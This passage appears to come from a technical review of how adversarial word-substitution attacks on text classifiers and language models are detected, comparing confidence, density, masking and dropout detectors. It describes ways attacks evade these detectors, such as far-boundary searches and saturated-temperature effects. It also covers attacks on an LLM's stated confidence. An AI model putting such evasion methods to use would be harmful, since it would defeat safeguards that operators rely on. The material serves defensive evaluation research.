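Yoo and colleagues describe two ways to build a test set, both of which leave out failed attacks. In Scenario 1, they split the test texts into two groups, attack the correctly classified texts in one, and take the clean texts from the other. In Scenario 2, the adversarial and clean examples come from the same texts, so the test set contains the original of each adversarial example. The ratio of adversarial to clean texts then depends on the attack's success rate. For TF-adj on IMDB, there was about one adversarial example for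 every nine clean texts, and the best detector's F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.74 while its AUROC barely changed.

Yoo and colleagues' own detector measures density in the last layer of BERT or RoBERTa, where each text is a vector of 768 numbers. Like Chiang and Lee's density score, it fits a distribution to each class, but it checks a text only against its predicted class. A plain fit works poorly because many of the 768 directions are nearly redundant, so inverting the covariance matrix magnifies tiny errors, and because a few stray training texts distort the distribution. The detector therefore compresses the vectors to 100 dimensions with kernel principal component analysis and fits each distribution only to the most compact subset of the training texts, by default just over half of them.

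This detector had the best AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. For BERT, it scored 0.95 to 0.99 on IMDB and AG-News but only 0.81 to 0.88 on SST-2, whose reviews have a median length of 16 words, compared with 161 for IMDB. Perplexity scored only 0.67 to 0.77 on IMDB. The comparison did not include the classifier's own confidence, which is the simplest candidate.

### Confidence and hidden layers

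Chiang and Lee tested confidence on the same attacks, using released BERT and RoBERTa classifiers already fine-tuned for IMDB, SST-2 and AG-News. For each test they sampled 500 in-distribution texts, 500 shifted texts and 500 adversarial examples, or fewer where an attack had produced too few. The shifted texts came from the other two datasets and Yelp.

They first compared vocabulary. Adversarial examples had nearly the same vocabulary profile as in-distribution text because the attacks had replaced less than a quarter of the words. Shifted text usually had a noticeably different profile, but IMDB film reviews could be closer to the average AG-News training text than AG-News's own test items were.

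The hidden representations separated the two kinds of unusual text more clearly. Shifted text looked unusual from the first of the 12 layers, and the second layer detected it best, with an AUROC of about 0.85 or more in every combination. Adversarial text became distinguishable from ordinary text only in the last three layers. A plausible explanation is that early layers mostly reflect words and topic, which the attack hardly changes, while late layers mostly reflect the class, which it changes.

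The classifiers' output confidence was near 1 for most in-distribution texts, but was spread down to $1/K$ for adversarial examples. On shifted text, it varied with the classifier and dataset. The AG-News classifier was quite confident about film reviews from SST-2, for example, but confidence fell sharply in other combinations.

The table compares the detection AUROC of BERT's maximum probability, from Chiang and Lee, with that of the density detector in Scenario 1, from Yoo and colleagues.

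| Dataset | Attack | Attack success rate | Maximum probability | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 99% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| IMDB | PWWS | 97% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| IMDB | BAE | 64% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| IMDB | TF-adj | 11% | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| AG-News | TextFooler | 81% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AG-News | PWWS | 57% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| AG-News | BAE | 14% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| AG-News | TF-adj | 5% | 0.88 | 0.98 |
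| SST-2 | TextFooler | 96% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 87% | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| SST-2 | BAE | 61% | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| SST-2 | TF-adj | 5% | 0.85 | Not tested |

For RoBERTa, the maximum probability had AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.99. Chiang and Lee conclude that it is simpler than density and equally powerful. This is roughly true for attacks that usually succeed, but on the three rarely successful attacks for which both figures exist, the maximum probability's AUROC is 0.08 to 0.17 lower than density's.

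The choice of clean texts may account for part of this gap. Yoo and colleagues drew theirs from the whole test set. Chiang and Lee used the originals of other texts on which the same attack had succeeded, and added originals from failed attacks when there were too few. An attack that succeeds on one text in ten probably succeeds on the texts the classifier was already least sure of. The classifier's confidence on the clean set would then be unusually low, and the adversarial examples would stand out less. Chiang and Lee warn that their TF-adj samples for SST-2 and AG-News are small (40 texts for BERT on SST-2), but the IMDB test with an AUROC of 0.82 used all 500 texts.

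They also answer the objection that low confidence would be a trivial sign of an attack because attacks are designed to make a classifier unsure. They reply that attacks are designed to make the classifier wrong, and that it could be wrong with high confidence. They are right about the attacker's goal but overlook the stopping rule, which favours low confidence whatever the goal.

### A detector in two stages

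Because shifted text is detectable in the network's early layers and adversarial text at the output, Chiang and Lee run the two tests in sequence. The first stage uses the density score from the second layer to remove shifted text. The second stage labels the remaining text as adversarial if its maximum probability is low and as in-distribution otherwise. Removing shifted text first keeps the classifier's inconsistent confidence on it from affecting the second stage, provided that the first stage catches all of it.

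Chiang and Lee calculated the second-stage AUROCs in the table without any shifted text, on the grounds that the first stage, which filters it out, was nearly perfect. But the first stage's AUROC with BERT ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, and 0.86 leaves many errors. The second stage labels a shifted text that gets through as an attack if the classifier is unsure of it, and as ordinary text if the classifier is confident.

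An appendix reports results from running both stages together, with each threshold set to flag 5% of held-out in-distribution text without using any shifted or adversarial examples. Because each stage flags 5%, the two together can mislabel up to 10% of in-distribution text. The BERT version sorted between 53% and 92% of texts correctly into the three groups, compared with about a third for guessing. The lowest figure was for AG-News with BAE attacks and Yelp reviews, although the two stages had AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.89 when tested separately.

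### Attacked or merely wrong

Successful attacks are all errors and most clean predictions are correct, so a score that only tracks errors will seem to detect attacks. Chiang and Lee included clean texts only if the classifier had labelled them correctly, so their AUROCs for detecting attacks also measure how well the score separates errors from correct predictions.

Scenario 1 is slightly better, because the clean texts include some that the classifier gets wrong. Let $a$ be the accuracy on clean text. The detection AUROC is then a weighted average:

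$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_r + (1-a)\,A_w$$

Here $A_r$ is the AUROC for separating adversarial examples from clean texts with right answers, and $A_w$ is the AUROC for separating them from clean texts with wrong answers. A score that ranks every wrong answer above every right one, but contains no information about whether anyone altered the text, has $A_r = 1$ and $A_w = 0.5$. Its detection AUROC is $(1+a)/2$, where $a$ is the classifier's clean accuracy. BERT's clean accuracy was 91.9% on IMDB, 92.4% on SST-2 and 94.2% on AG-News, so this score would reach 0.96 or 0.97 on each. It would rank among the best attack detectors in the literature even though it can't distinguish adversarial examples from clean texts that the classifier gets wrong.

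The true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate, another common metric on this benchmark, is even less informative here. BERT misclassifies fewer than 10% of clean texts on all three datasets. A perfect error detector could therefore flag every misclassified text, clean or adversarial, and reach a true positive rate of 100% while keeping its false positive rate below 10%.

Some of the density results exceed what pure error detection allows. Since $A_r$ can't be above 1, $A_w$ must be at least $(\text{AUROC} - a)/(1-a)$. For TF-adj on IMDB, the AUROC was 0.987, so $A_w$ was at least about 0.84, and the density detector must have distinguished those adversarial examples from ordinary mistakes. For TextFooler on IMDB, the minimum is about 0.72. On SST-2, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no useful minimum.

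Even that doesn't prove that the detector recognises altered wording. TF-adj can make only small changes, so its examples probably end very close to the boundary between classes, while a classifier may be confidently wrong about an ordinary review. A score that is high near the boundary would separate TF-adj's examples from such errors because the attack stopped there.

### Controls that would separate them

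In three kinds of text, alteration and error do not go together. The last two columns give the expected values for a score that responds only to errors and for one that responds only to altered wording.

| Control | Altered | Wrong | Error score | Wording score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text that the classifier gets wrong | No | Yes | High | Low |
| Failed attack | Yes | No | Low | High |
| Random synonyms, as many as the attack used | Yes | Rarely | Low | High |

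Failed attacks and random substitutions test different things. In a failed attack, the search for substitutions that change the label may still have cut the classifier's confidence in the right answer from 0.98 to 0.55. Random substitutions also produce odd wording, but without the search. If an uncertainty score rises on failed attacks but not on random substitutions, it is responding to the push towards the decision boundary.

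In an appendix, Yoo and colleagues ran the failed-attack control using their density detector and the plain fit, counting both failed and successful attempts as attacks. Detection hardly changed for TextFooler and PWWS, which seldom fail on most of the datasets, but dropped drastically for BAE and TF-adj. A pure error detector would show the same pattern because it would treat failed attempts like any other correctly labelled text. On IMDB, its AUROC would fall from 0.96 to 0.78 for BAE and to 0.51 for TF-adj.

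Yoo and colleagues themselves point out another possible cause of the drop: some failed attempts are almost identical to the original text, and no detector could or should flag those. Grouping the failures by the number of words replaced would help to separate the explanations. So would reporting the clean mistakes separately, which Scenario 1 makes possible without new attacks.

Altered text can be harmful even when the classifier labels it correctly. Yoo and colleagues give the example of a company that collects reviews to learn what customers think, which might want to discard manipulated reviews even if their labels are right. For an operator who only wants to catch wrong labels, flagging these reviews wastes the time of whoever checks them. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) shows that an attacker can exploit the difference between altered and mislabeled text by altering texts that the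 classifier still labels correctly. This lowered the average accuracy of three detectors by 20 to 71 points.

Research on detecting AI-written text has a similar problem, and its control, altering both human and machine-written text, would carry over. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill, 2026) notes that earlier tests usually altered only the machine-written text. When Shill altered both, reported gains in AUROC vanished. At a threshold that flagged 1% of clean human documents, detectors flagged up to 100% of the altered human ones.

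### Later detectors

Newer detectors score higher on much the same test. Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, added five attacks to the benchmark, including some that change characters. Their detector makes many random cuts through the space of hidden representations. For each cut, it computes the share of training texts of the predicted class that lie on the same side as the new text. A low average means the text lies at the edge of its class. The detector's AUROC, averaged over datasets and attacks, was 0.92 for BERT and 0.93 for RoBERTa. But when it caught 90% of the attacks, it also flagged about 30% of clean texts. If ten texts in a thousand were attacks, it would catch nine of them and wrongly flag about 300 clean texts.

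In some of their IMDB tests, drawing a different sample of clean texts changed the false positive rate by more than 30 points, so comparisons between detectors that use different clean samples, like the one between confidence and density above, need caution.

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly for manipulation. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has swapped in, to pick the five most suspicious tokens in a text. The detector then hides those tokens and measures how much the classifier's probability for its original answer changes. In one example, an attack had caused the classifier to label a sports story "Sci/Tech" with a confidence of 0.63. With the suspicious tokens hidden, the label returned to "Sports" with a confidence of 0.98. For BERT, the AUROC ranged from 0.965 to 0.989 on IMDB, AG-News and Yelp.

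This score measures whether the classifier's answer depends on odd-looking words. An ordinary mistake need not depend on them, so the score is more likely than confidence to detect attacks and not just errors. The benchmark results can't confirm this, because an ideal error detector would score almost as well. The method also relies on the stopping rule. Zhu and colleagues assume that attacks often push a text only just across the boundary, where hiding a few words can reverse the answer.

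### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, also hide words, but they measure the effect on the hidden representation instead of the output. GPS averages the last-layer vectors of a text $T$ into one vector $e(T)$. It ranks the words by importance, hides each of the top 20 in turn, and computes the sensitivity to word $k$ as

$$s_k = 1 - \cos\bigl(e(T),\, e(T \text{ without word } k)\bigr)$$

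A small recurrent network then takes the sensitivities and importance scores in word order and classifies the text as adversarial or not. Unlike the density detectors, this network must be trained on labelled adversarial examples. Tuck and Verma attacked RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers for IMDB, AG-News and Yelp with TextFooler, BERT-Attack (which finds replacements with a language model) and DeepWordBug (which changes characters). They excluded failed attacks.

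Hiding a word moved the vector about twice as far in adversarial text as in clean text, 0.028 against 0.014 on average. The instability seems to affect the text as a whole, as one would expect near a boundary between classes, and not just the altered words, as Tuck and Verma hypothesise. Hiding 20 random words gave almost the same ratio between adversarial and clean text as hiding the 20 most important, 1.88 against 1.93. In a short news item, 20 random words would include many of the altered ones, but they make up only about an eighth of a typical IMDB review, so they would miss most of the altered words there.

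The choice of words mattered much more for the final decision. With words ranked by gradients, which measure how strongly each word affects the classifier's loss, accuracy averaged 0.885 over 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack, and ranged from 0.755 to 0.968. With words chosen at random, it averaged 0.775. Tuck and Verma's summary figure of over 85% is an average, and five of the six results for BERT-Attack were below 85%.

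They attribute the advantage of gradients to finding the altered words more reliably. For the two word-level attacks, ranking methods that placed altered words higher did tend to give better detection, but there was no such relation for DeepWordBug or on IMDB. The gradients may also help in a simpler way. With two classes, the gradient of the loss for the predicted label with respect to a word vector $e_j$ is

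$$\nabla_{e_j} \ell = -(1-p)\,\nabla_{e_j} \Delta$$

where $p$ is the confidence and $\Delta$ the difference between the logits. The factor $1-p$ is 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99 and 0.40 at a confidence of 0.60. All else being equal, a text near the boundary has importance scores 40 times as large. The recurrent network receives those scores as input, so it may partly be using the classifier's confidence under another name.

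Using confidence alone as a detector on the same texts would test this, but Tuck and Verma compare GPS only with two other specialised detectors. An extended version, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), reports AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.92 for a variant that uses a more elaborate gradient method. These results are for TextFooler attacks on a RoBERTa classifier for AG-News. Chiang and Lee's maximum probability detector reached 0.93 for the same attack, classifier model and dataset without training on attacks, though the test texts were different.

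Tuck and Verma also trained the detector on one attack and tested it on another, using IMDB and Yelp.

| Training attack | New attack | F1, training attack | F1, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | DeepWordBug | 0.904 | 0.915 |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 0.904 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 0.844 | 0.875 |
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | 0.844 | 0.862 |
| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.943 | 0.875 |
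| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 0.943 | 0.649 |

Most of the transfers work well, but the detector trained on misspellings has the best score on its own attack and the worst on a new one. Its F1 against BERT-Attack is 0.649, below the 0.67 for flagging every text, so by this measure its training was of no use there. The detector trained on BERT-Attack has the lowest score on its own attack but the most even results on the other two, which makes it the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know what attack to expect.

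## Attacks that aim at the confidence score

Standard word-substitution attacks tend to stop near the decision boundary, and Yin and colleagues checked how much detection depends on this. The classifier's two highest class probabilities were close together on the adversarial examples that Yoo and colleagues' density detector caught, and far apart on those it missed. The detector was mostly recognising texts near the boundary, and an attacker can get further from the boundary by searching a little longer.

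### Searching past the boundary

Yin and colleagues added one condition to the definition of an adversarial example. The classifier's confidence in the wrong label must reach a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$p\bigl(f(x^*) \mid x^*\bigr) \ge \epsilon$$

They call the results far-boundary examples. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.9 for SST-2, Yelp and AG-News and to 0.7 for SNLI, so that mean confidence on the attacked texts would roughly match that on clean ones. In one sports story, replacing "rock" with "trembles" made the classifier predict a wrong label with confidence 0.57. Replacing "still" with "again" as well raised the confidence to 0.95.

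Getting the extra confidence makes an attack only slightly harder. With TextFooler, the far-boundary search needed between 4% and 19% more queries than the standard one, depending on the dataset, and its success rate was at most about 5 points lower. On SST-2 the success rate fell only from 95.1% to 94.8%. Success rates fell more for attacks with fewer possible changes to choose from. A misspelling attack on SNLI succeeded on 74% of texts with the standard search and 51% with the far-boundary search.

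The table shows what share of TextFooler examples against BERT each detector caught at a 10% false positive rate. The first figure in each cell is for standard examples and the second is for far-boundary ones.

| Dataset | Maximum probability | Density | Perplexity | ADDMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 64.0 → 31.2 | 62.9 → 31.9 | 31.2 → 41.9 | 67.1 → 62.0 |
| AG-News | 95.2 → 82.0 | 96.0 → 71.9 | 76.1 → 83.3 | 99.2 → 97.5 |
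| Yelp | 73.9 → 66.0 | 72.0 → 31.5 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 78.7 → 72.8 |
| SNLI | 56.7 → 26.8 | 46.3 → 43.1 | 40.2 → 44.1 | 68.9 → 53.6 |

The maximum probability lost about half of its detections on SST-2 and SNLI. Density did even worse on Yelp, although it doesn't use the output probabilities. Perplexity improved on all four datasets, probably because a longer search replaces more words and makes the text odder. But it started low, and it detected far-boundary examples better than the maximum probability only on SST-2, AG-News and SNLI.

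AUROC understates much of the damage. On SST-2, the maximum probability's AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.82 while its detection rate halved. An invented example shows how AUROC can stay high when detection fails. Suppose 85 of 100 clean texts have a confidence of 0.99, and the other 15 are spread between 0.5 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.65. Every attacked text has a confidence of 0.94. Mean confidence is then 0.94 on both kinds of text, so the confidence drop is zero. The AUROC is 0.85, because 85% of clean texts have higher confidence than the attacked ones. But an operator who can check only 10% of clean texts has to set the threshold below 0.8, which catches none of the attacks.

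The real results also suggest that an attacker who demanded higher confidence could do better. Every far-boundary example on SST-2 has a confidence of at least 0.9, and the maximum probability still caught 31.2% of them, so the threshold for flagging text must have been above 0.9. On Yelp it caught 66.0%, so the threshold there must also have been above 0.9. BERT is so confident on most clean reviews that 0.9 still looks low. The far-boundary search raises the confidence at which the attack stops from just over 0.5 to just over 0.9, but examples still collect near that point. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.99 would presumably let more of them pass as clean, but require more queries and lower the success rate.

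Yin and colleagues' BERT results contradict their claim that existing detectors are worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples. They compare F1 with a baseline of 0.5, but random flagging at a 10% false positive rate has an F1 of about 0.17. The density detector's F1 of 0.45 on SST-2 means that it caught three times as many attacks as random flagging would. The lowest BERT result was for the maximum probability on SNLI with misspellings. It caught 10.2% of far-boundary examples, which is chance level at that threshold, and its AUROC was 0.65. In a smaller test on a BiLSTM, an older kind of network, the density detector fell slightly below chance on standard examples, with an F1 of 0.156, but its F1 was higher on far-boundary ones.

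### Combining dropout and masking

Yin and colleagues built their own detector, ADDMU, on the idea that a classifier can give a wrong answer a high probability and still be unsure of it in other ways. If two or three planted words hold a prediction in place, hiding some of them or switching off part of the network may shake it loose. For BERT, ADDMU works as follows:

1. It computes the dropout variance over ten passes. To make this score steadier, it averages the variance over ten copies of the text in which a tenth of the tokens are masked.
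2. It computes the masking score from 100 other copies, in which 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the tokens are masked. This score is higher the more probability the original prediction loses. (For SNLI, whose sentences are short, there are only 25 copies, with 10% masked.)
3. It turns each score into a p-value, which is the share of clean reference texts with a score at least as high. Let $q_m$ be the p-value for the dropout score and $q_d$ the one for the masking score.
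4. It multiplies the two and flags the texts with the smallest product.

Suppose 5% of clean texts have a dropout score as high as a given review's, and 10% have a masking score as high. The product is 0.005. A review with p-values of 0.5% and 100% would get the same product, so one very unusual score is enough to raise suspicion. If the two scores were independent on clean text, the chance of a product of $c$ or less would be

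$$P(q_m q_d \le c) = c\,(1 - \ln c)$$

which is about 3% for $c = 0.005$. This is Fisher's method for combining p-values. The scores are probably not independent, since both should rise near the decision boundary, but this does little harm here. Yin and colleagues set the detection threshold by the false positive rate on clean texts, so only the order of the products matters.

ADDMU had the best detection rate in every row of the table. On standard SST-2 examples, it beat the maximum probability by only three points and needed roughly 200 runs of the classifier per text instead of one. Used alone, its dropout score caught 51.9% of those examples and its masking score 60.6%, both less than the maximum probability caught. On far-boundary examples from the same dataset, ADDMU led by 31 points. There were 295 of these examples, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Some other sets were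 much smaller, and one had only 90 examples.

Far-boundary attacks still lowered ADDMU's detection rate in some tests. Yin and colleagues say that ADDMU kept over 90% of its performance, which is true of AUROC but not of the detection rate. Against TextBugger, an attack that mostly alters characters, the detection rate on SST-2 fell from 73.3% to 50.5%. Some of the misses may not be failures, because people who relabelled the missed texts found that the alterations had changed the sentiment of many of them.

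The comparison also favours ADDMU somewhat. Yin and colleagues attacked 100 held-out texts per dataset and used them to choose ADDMU's number of runs, dropout rate and masking rates, although they call their setting unsupervised because no detector is trained on adversarial examples. The maximum probability has no settings to tune. The best settings for RoBERTa differed from those for BERT, so an operator with another classifier would need their own attacked texts to tune ADDMU. Tuning could explain a lead of three points but is much less likely to explain one of 31.

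A larger gap in the evidence is that the experiments include no attack on ADDMU itself. The far-boundary search targets only the classifier's ordinary output probability, so the results show that ADDMU withstands an attack on a different score. An attack on ADDMU would continue searching until the dropout and masking scores also looked normal. This search would be slow, because each candidate text would need about 200 runs, and the random masks would make its results noisy, but neither obstacle rules it out. Maximum probability also looked like a good detector until someone wrote a search that targeted it.

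### When the confidence scale disturbs the search

TextFooler and similar attacks use the confidence score to guide their search, so a classifier whose scores carry little information can seem robust simply because the search is poorly guided. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* with DeBERTa, a pretrained encoder that they fine-tuned on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.

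They divided one trained classifier's logits by a very small temperature, which pushed nearly every confidence score towards 1, and then ran each attack again. In a third version, the attacker first fitted a new temperature on labelled clean reviews, used the recalibrated scores to search for altered texts, and then tried those texts on the overconfident classifier. All figures are percentages.

| | Ordinary scores | Extreme temperature | Attacker recalibrates |
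|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean text | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Mean confidence, clean text | 97.08 | 99.98 | 90.36 |
| Mean confidence, PWWS attack | 86.04 | 99.95 | 75.88 |
| Accuracy, PWWS attack | 20.4 | 59.3 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy, TextFooler attack | 17.8 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| Accuracy, BAE attack | 31.4 | 37.7 | 31.4 |
| Accuracy, DeepWordBug attack | 20.1 | 65.6 | 21.6 |

Changing one number appeared to triple the classifier's accuracy under TextFooler, but recalibration removed the entire gain. The classifier still gave every text the same label as before the change, so the adversarial examples still existed, and TextFooler's search had failed to find them.

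Rounding probably explains most of the failure. Suppose the logit difference for a positive review is 4, and deleting one word lowers it to 3 while deleting another lowers it to 2. At a temperature of 1 the confidences are 0.982, 0.953 and 0.881, so the attack ranks the second word as more important. At a temperature of 0.1 the differences become 40, 30 and 20. All three confidences are then so close to 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1, and the two words tie. Raina and colleagues compared how TextFooler ranked the words of each review under the ordinary and extreme temperatures, and the rank correlation averaged only 0.29. With two classes, temperature preserves the order of confidences, so TextFooler's ranking would have stayed the same under exact arithmetic.

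A very large temperature, the opposite extreme, disturbed the search less. Mean confidence was 50.00007%, and accuracy under TextFooler was 21.0%, only three points above the ordinary figure. Fitting a temperature on clean reviews did not undo the effect here, because it left confidence at almost exactly 50%. Choosing the temperature at which attacks succeeded most often brought accuracy under attack back down to 17.8%.

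Under PWWS, confidence dropped by 11.0 points with ordinary scores, 0.03 points at the extreme temperature and 14.5 points after recalibration. Raina and colleagues repeated the search each time and so measured confidence on different altered texts, which means the differences combine the effects of temperature and text. Scoring one fixed set of altered reviews at all three temperatures would separate the two effects.

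The calibration gap can mislead even more. If the averages cover every attacked review, including those on which the attack failed, the gap under PWWS is 66 points for the ordinary classifier and 41 points for the one at the extreme temperature. The classifier with useless probabilities looks better calibrated under attack, because the attack found fewer mistakes. (Raina and colleagues also list an ECE of 48.8% for the ordinary classifier. That is too high for their clean text, where confidence and accuracy allow 14% at most, and too low for the attacked text.)

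Developers can create this illusion by accident. One recent adversarial training method scales every gradient to the same length, and the resulting classifier had a mean confidence of 99.97%. Its accuracy under TextFooler fell from 56.5% to 18.4% once the attacker recalibrated. Scaling the gradients in ordinary training, without adversarial examples, had nearly the same effect. The pattern also appeared with BERT and RoBERTa and on other datasets. On AG-News, for example, the extreme temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%.

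An operator would gain limited protection by deliberately publishing saturated scores to disrupt attacks while keeping the logits private for review decisions. Raina and colleagues took texts that fooled an ordinary classifier and gave them to the adversarially trained one. Its accuracy fell from 87.9% to about 50%, although the attack did not use its scores. If the operator kept only the saturated scores, rounding would also erase much of the information needed to rank answers for review.

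Training at a high temperature did improve robustness. Raina and colleagues trained a classifier at a temperature of 200, which forces the network to spread its logits further apart. After recalibration, its accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for the same training at a temperature of 1, and clean accuracy fell by one point. This eight-point gain is a fraction of the apparent gain from the extreme temperature.

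In tests of uncertainty, recalibrating a classifier before attacking it may produce different adversarial examples than attacking it first. A small drop in confidence may also come from a weak search for adversarial examples. Reporting the attack's temperature and success rate would let readers distinguish the effect of recalibration from that of a weak search.

### Spoiling the ranking without new mistakes: evidence from images

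An attacker can also change a classifier's confidence without changing its predictions. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, did this with image classifiers. They changed the pixels slightly to lower the network's confidence when it was right and raise it when it was wrong. If a change altered the predicted label, they halved its size and tried again, up to a fixed number of times. If every attempt altered the label, they left the image unchanged. The attack aims to turn a classifier that is less confident when it is wrong, like the invented model B, into one that is more confident when it is wrong, like model C.

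They tested five networks on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet. The attacker could see each network's predicted labels but not its internals, and used ten other networks to compute the pixel changes. The table shows results for two limits on how much each pixel value could change, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the AURC of a random ranking.

| Network | Accuracy | AURC, no attack | AURC, limit 0.005 | AURC, limit 0.05 | Random ranking |
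|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 0.070 | 0.437 | 0.457 | 0.240 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7% | 0.069 | 0.185 | 0.301 | 0.223 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 0.090 | 0.237 | 0.318 | 0.282 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.067 | 0.210 | 0.360 | 0.229 |
| VGG16 | 73.5% | 0.081 | 0.208 | 0.298 | 0.265 |

Accuracy did not change under attack. At the larger limit, the confidence scores of all five networks separated right answers from wrong ones worse than chance. At the smaller limit, about one brightness level out of 255, this happened only to ResNet50, which was an easier target because the ten networks used to prepare the attack were also ResNet50s. When the attacker had full access to EfficientNetB0, a limit of 0.005 was enough that almost all of the most confident 20% of its answers were wrong. Keeping only those answers would have kept nearly all of the network's mistakes.

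Uncertainty scores that need more computation helped only a little. An ensemble of five ResNet50s reached an AURC of 0.279 at the smaller limit when the attacker used networks of the same type, and 0.182 when the attacker used other types. For VGG16, the entropy of the average over 30 dropout passes gave 0.189, against 0.208 for the plain maximum probability. When the attacker had full access, attacking the ordinary softmax score often harmed the dropout score more than attacking the dropout score directly did. An attack on one score can therefore harm another, which is a reason for caution about ADDMU. But ADDMU measures the variance between dropout passes, not the entropy of their average, and it still performed fairly well when the far-boundary search targeted the softmax score.

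The attacker must know which of the network's answers are right to decide whether to raise or lower its confidence in each one. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that an attacker could use another accurate model to make a good guess. They also point out that some attackers don't care which answers are right. For example, someone trying to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every loan approval and lower it in every refusal.

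None of this is evidence about text. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so each replacement may shift the confidence by a large step or change the label. Still, text attacks already produce both halves of the effect. A failed word-substitution attack often leaves a right answer with lower confidence, and a far-boundary search produces a wrong answer with high confidence. An attacker who mixed the two could damage the ranking of a classifier's answers by confidence, though the far-boundary half would add new mistakes. An attack that changed only the confidence would have to raise it on texts that the classifier already gets wrong.

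Attacks can also lower uncertainty without being designed to. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. The attacks altered only the image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, CLIP could be less uncertain about attacked images than about clean ones. They report the same trend on several other image datasets. CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.0% to 2.5% under AutoAttack. A detector that flags high uncertainty would do worse than chance at telling such attacked images from clean ones.

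A likely reason is that image attacks often maximise the loss, $-\log p(\text{correct class})$, and don't stop when the label changes. When the correct class has a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.9, and pushing that probability down to 0.01 raises the loss to 4.6. The lost probability goes to other classes, and if most of it goes to one of them, the network ends up confidently wrong. TextFooler would have stopped much earlier. The low confidence that makes many text attacks easy to detect is therefore partly a result of when they stop, and we can't assume that other attacks will produce it.

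Lu and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images so that its ranking of the classes and the overall strength of its evidence stayed close to what they were for the clean versions. Across 16 datasets, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 64.5% to 54.2%. The fine-tuned model was again more uncertain about attacked images than about clean ones.

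### Confidence that a language model states in words

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) measured the confidence that language models state in their answers to altered text, mainly with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both now old. They first used sentences from SST-2 that other researchers had altered to cause mistakes, without regard to confidence. The models' accuracy fell, but their average stated confidence fell by at most 5%.

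Obadinma and Zhu take this as a sign that stated confidence is robust. For an operator who wants a warning, it is closer to a weakness, because stated confidence hardly changed while the answers got worse. It could still have been useful if it was lower on the sentences the models got wrong. The averages don't show whether it was, but an error-ranking AUROC on the altered sentences would.

They then built attacks that search for edits to lower the stated confidence. These tests used questions about medicine, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning rather than sentiment. One attack replaced words with synonyms, as TextFooler does, and another replaced, swapped or removed words at random and kept the changes that lowered confidence. The table averages the results over both models, three datasets and four ways of asking for a confidence score.

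| | Synonyms | Random word changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in stated confidence, points | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Questions on which confidence fell | 29% | 43% |
| Average fall on those questions, points | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Right answers that changed | 22% | 42% |
| Wrong answers that changed | 35% | 74% |

The size of the drop in confidence depended heavily on the prompt. On medical questions, the synonym attack lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence from 94.0% to 93.7% when the prompt asked only for an answer and a percentage. When the prompt made the model rate each step of its reasoning first, the average fell from 62.5% to 53.3%. In a smaller test, the average fall for Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o was between 4 and 7 points, so a larger model did not remove the effect.

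Some of the drop in confidence may be due to chance. One of the four ways of asking averages several sampled answers, and these averages vary from run to run, so a search that tries many versions of a question and keeps the lowest score will find some reduction by chance. Asking the unaltered question equally often and keeping its lowest score would show how large this effect is. Removing a word can also make a question harder to understand, in which case lower confidence is appropriate.

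These attacks lower confidence, which mostly wastes an operator's time by sending more answers to a reviewer. An attacker who wants a wrong answer to avoid review would instead look for an altered text that the model misclassifies with high confidence. On SST-2, such an attacker may not need to search for high confidence specifically, since the models' average confidence stayed high on sentences altered only to cause mistakes.

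## What human readers say about altered text

Whether a classifier should lose confidence on an altered text depends on how the alteration affected the meaning. People who read altered texts often judge that the meaning has changed, although most tests assume that the meaning, and therefore the correct label, has stayed the same.

### Meaning kept, destroyed or reversed

Suppose an ideal two-class classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and someone then changes a few words.

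If an edit preserves the meaning, the probability should stay near 0.95. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of this kind of edit, in which "some clever bits" became "some clever traits" in a mixed film review. BERT's prediction went from "negative" at 61% to "positive" at 57%. Its confidence rightly stayed about the same, but its answer changed. When such an edit does make a real classifier answer wrongly, low confidence is useful because the answer can then be flagged for a reviewer.

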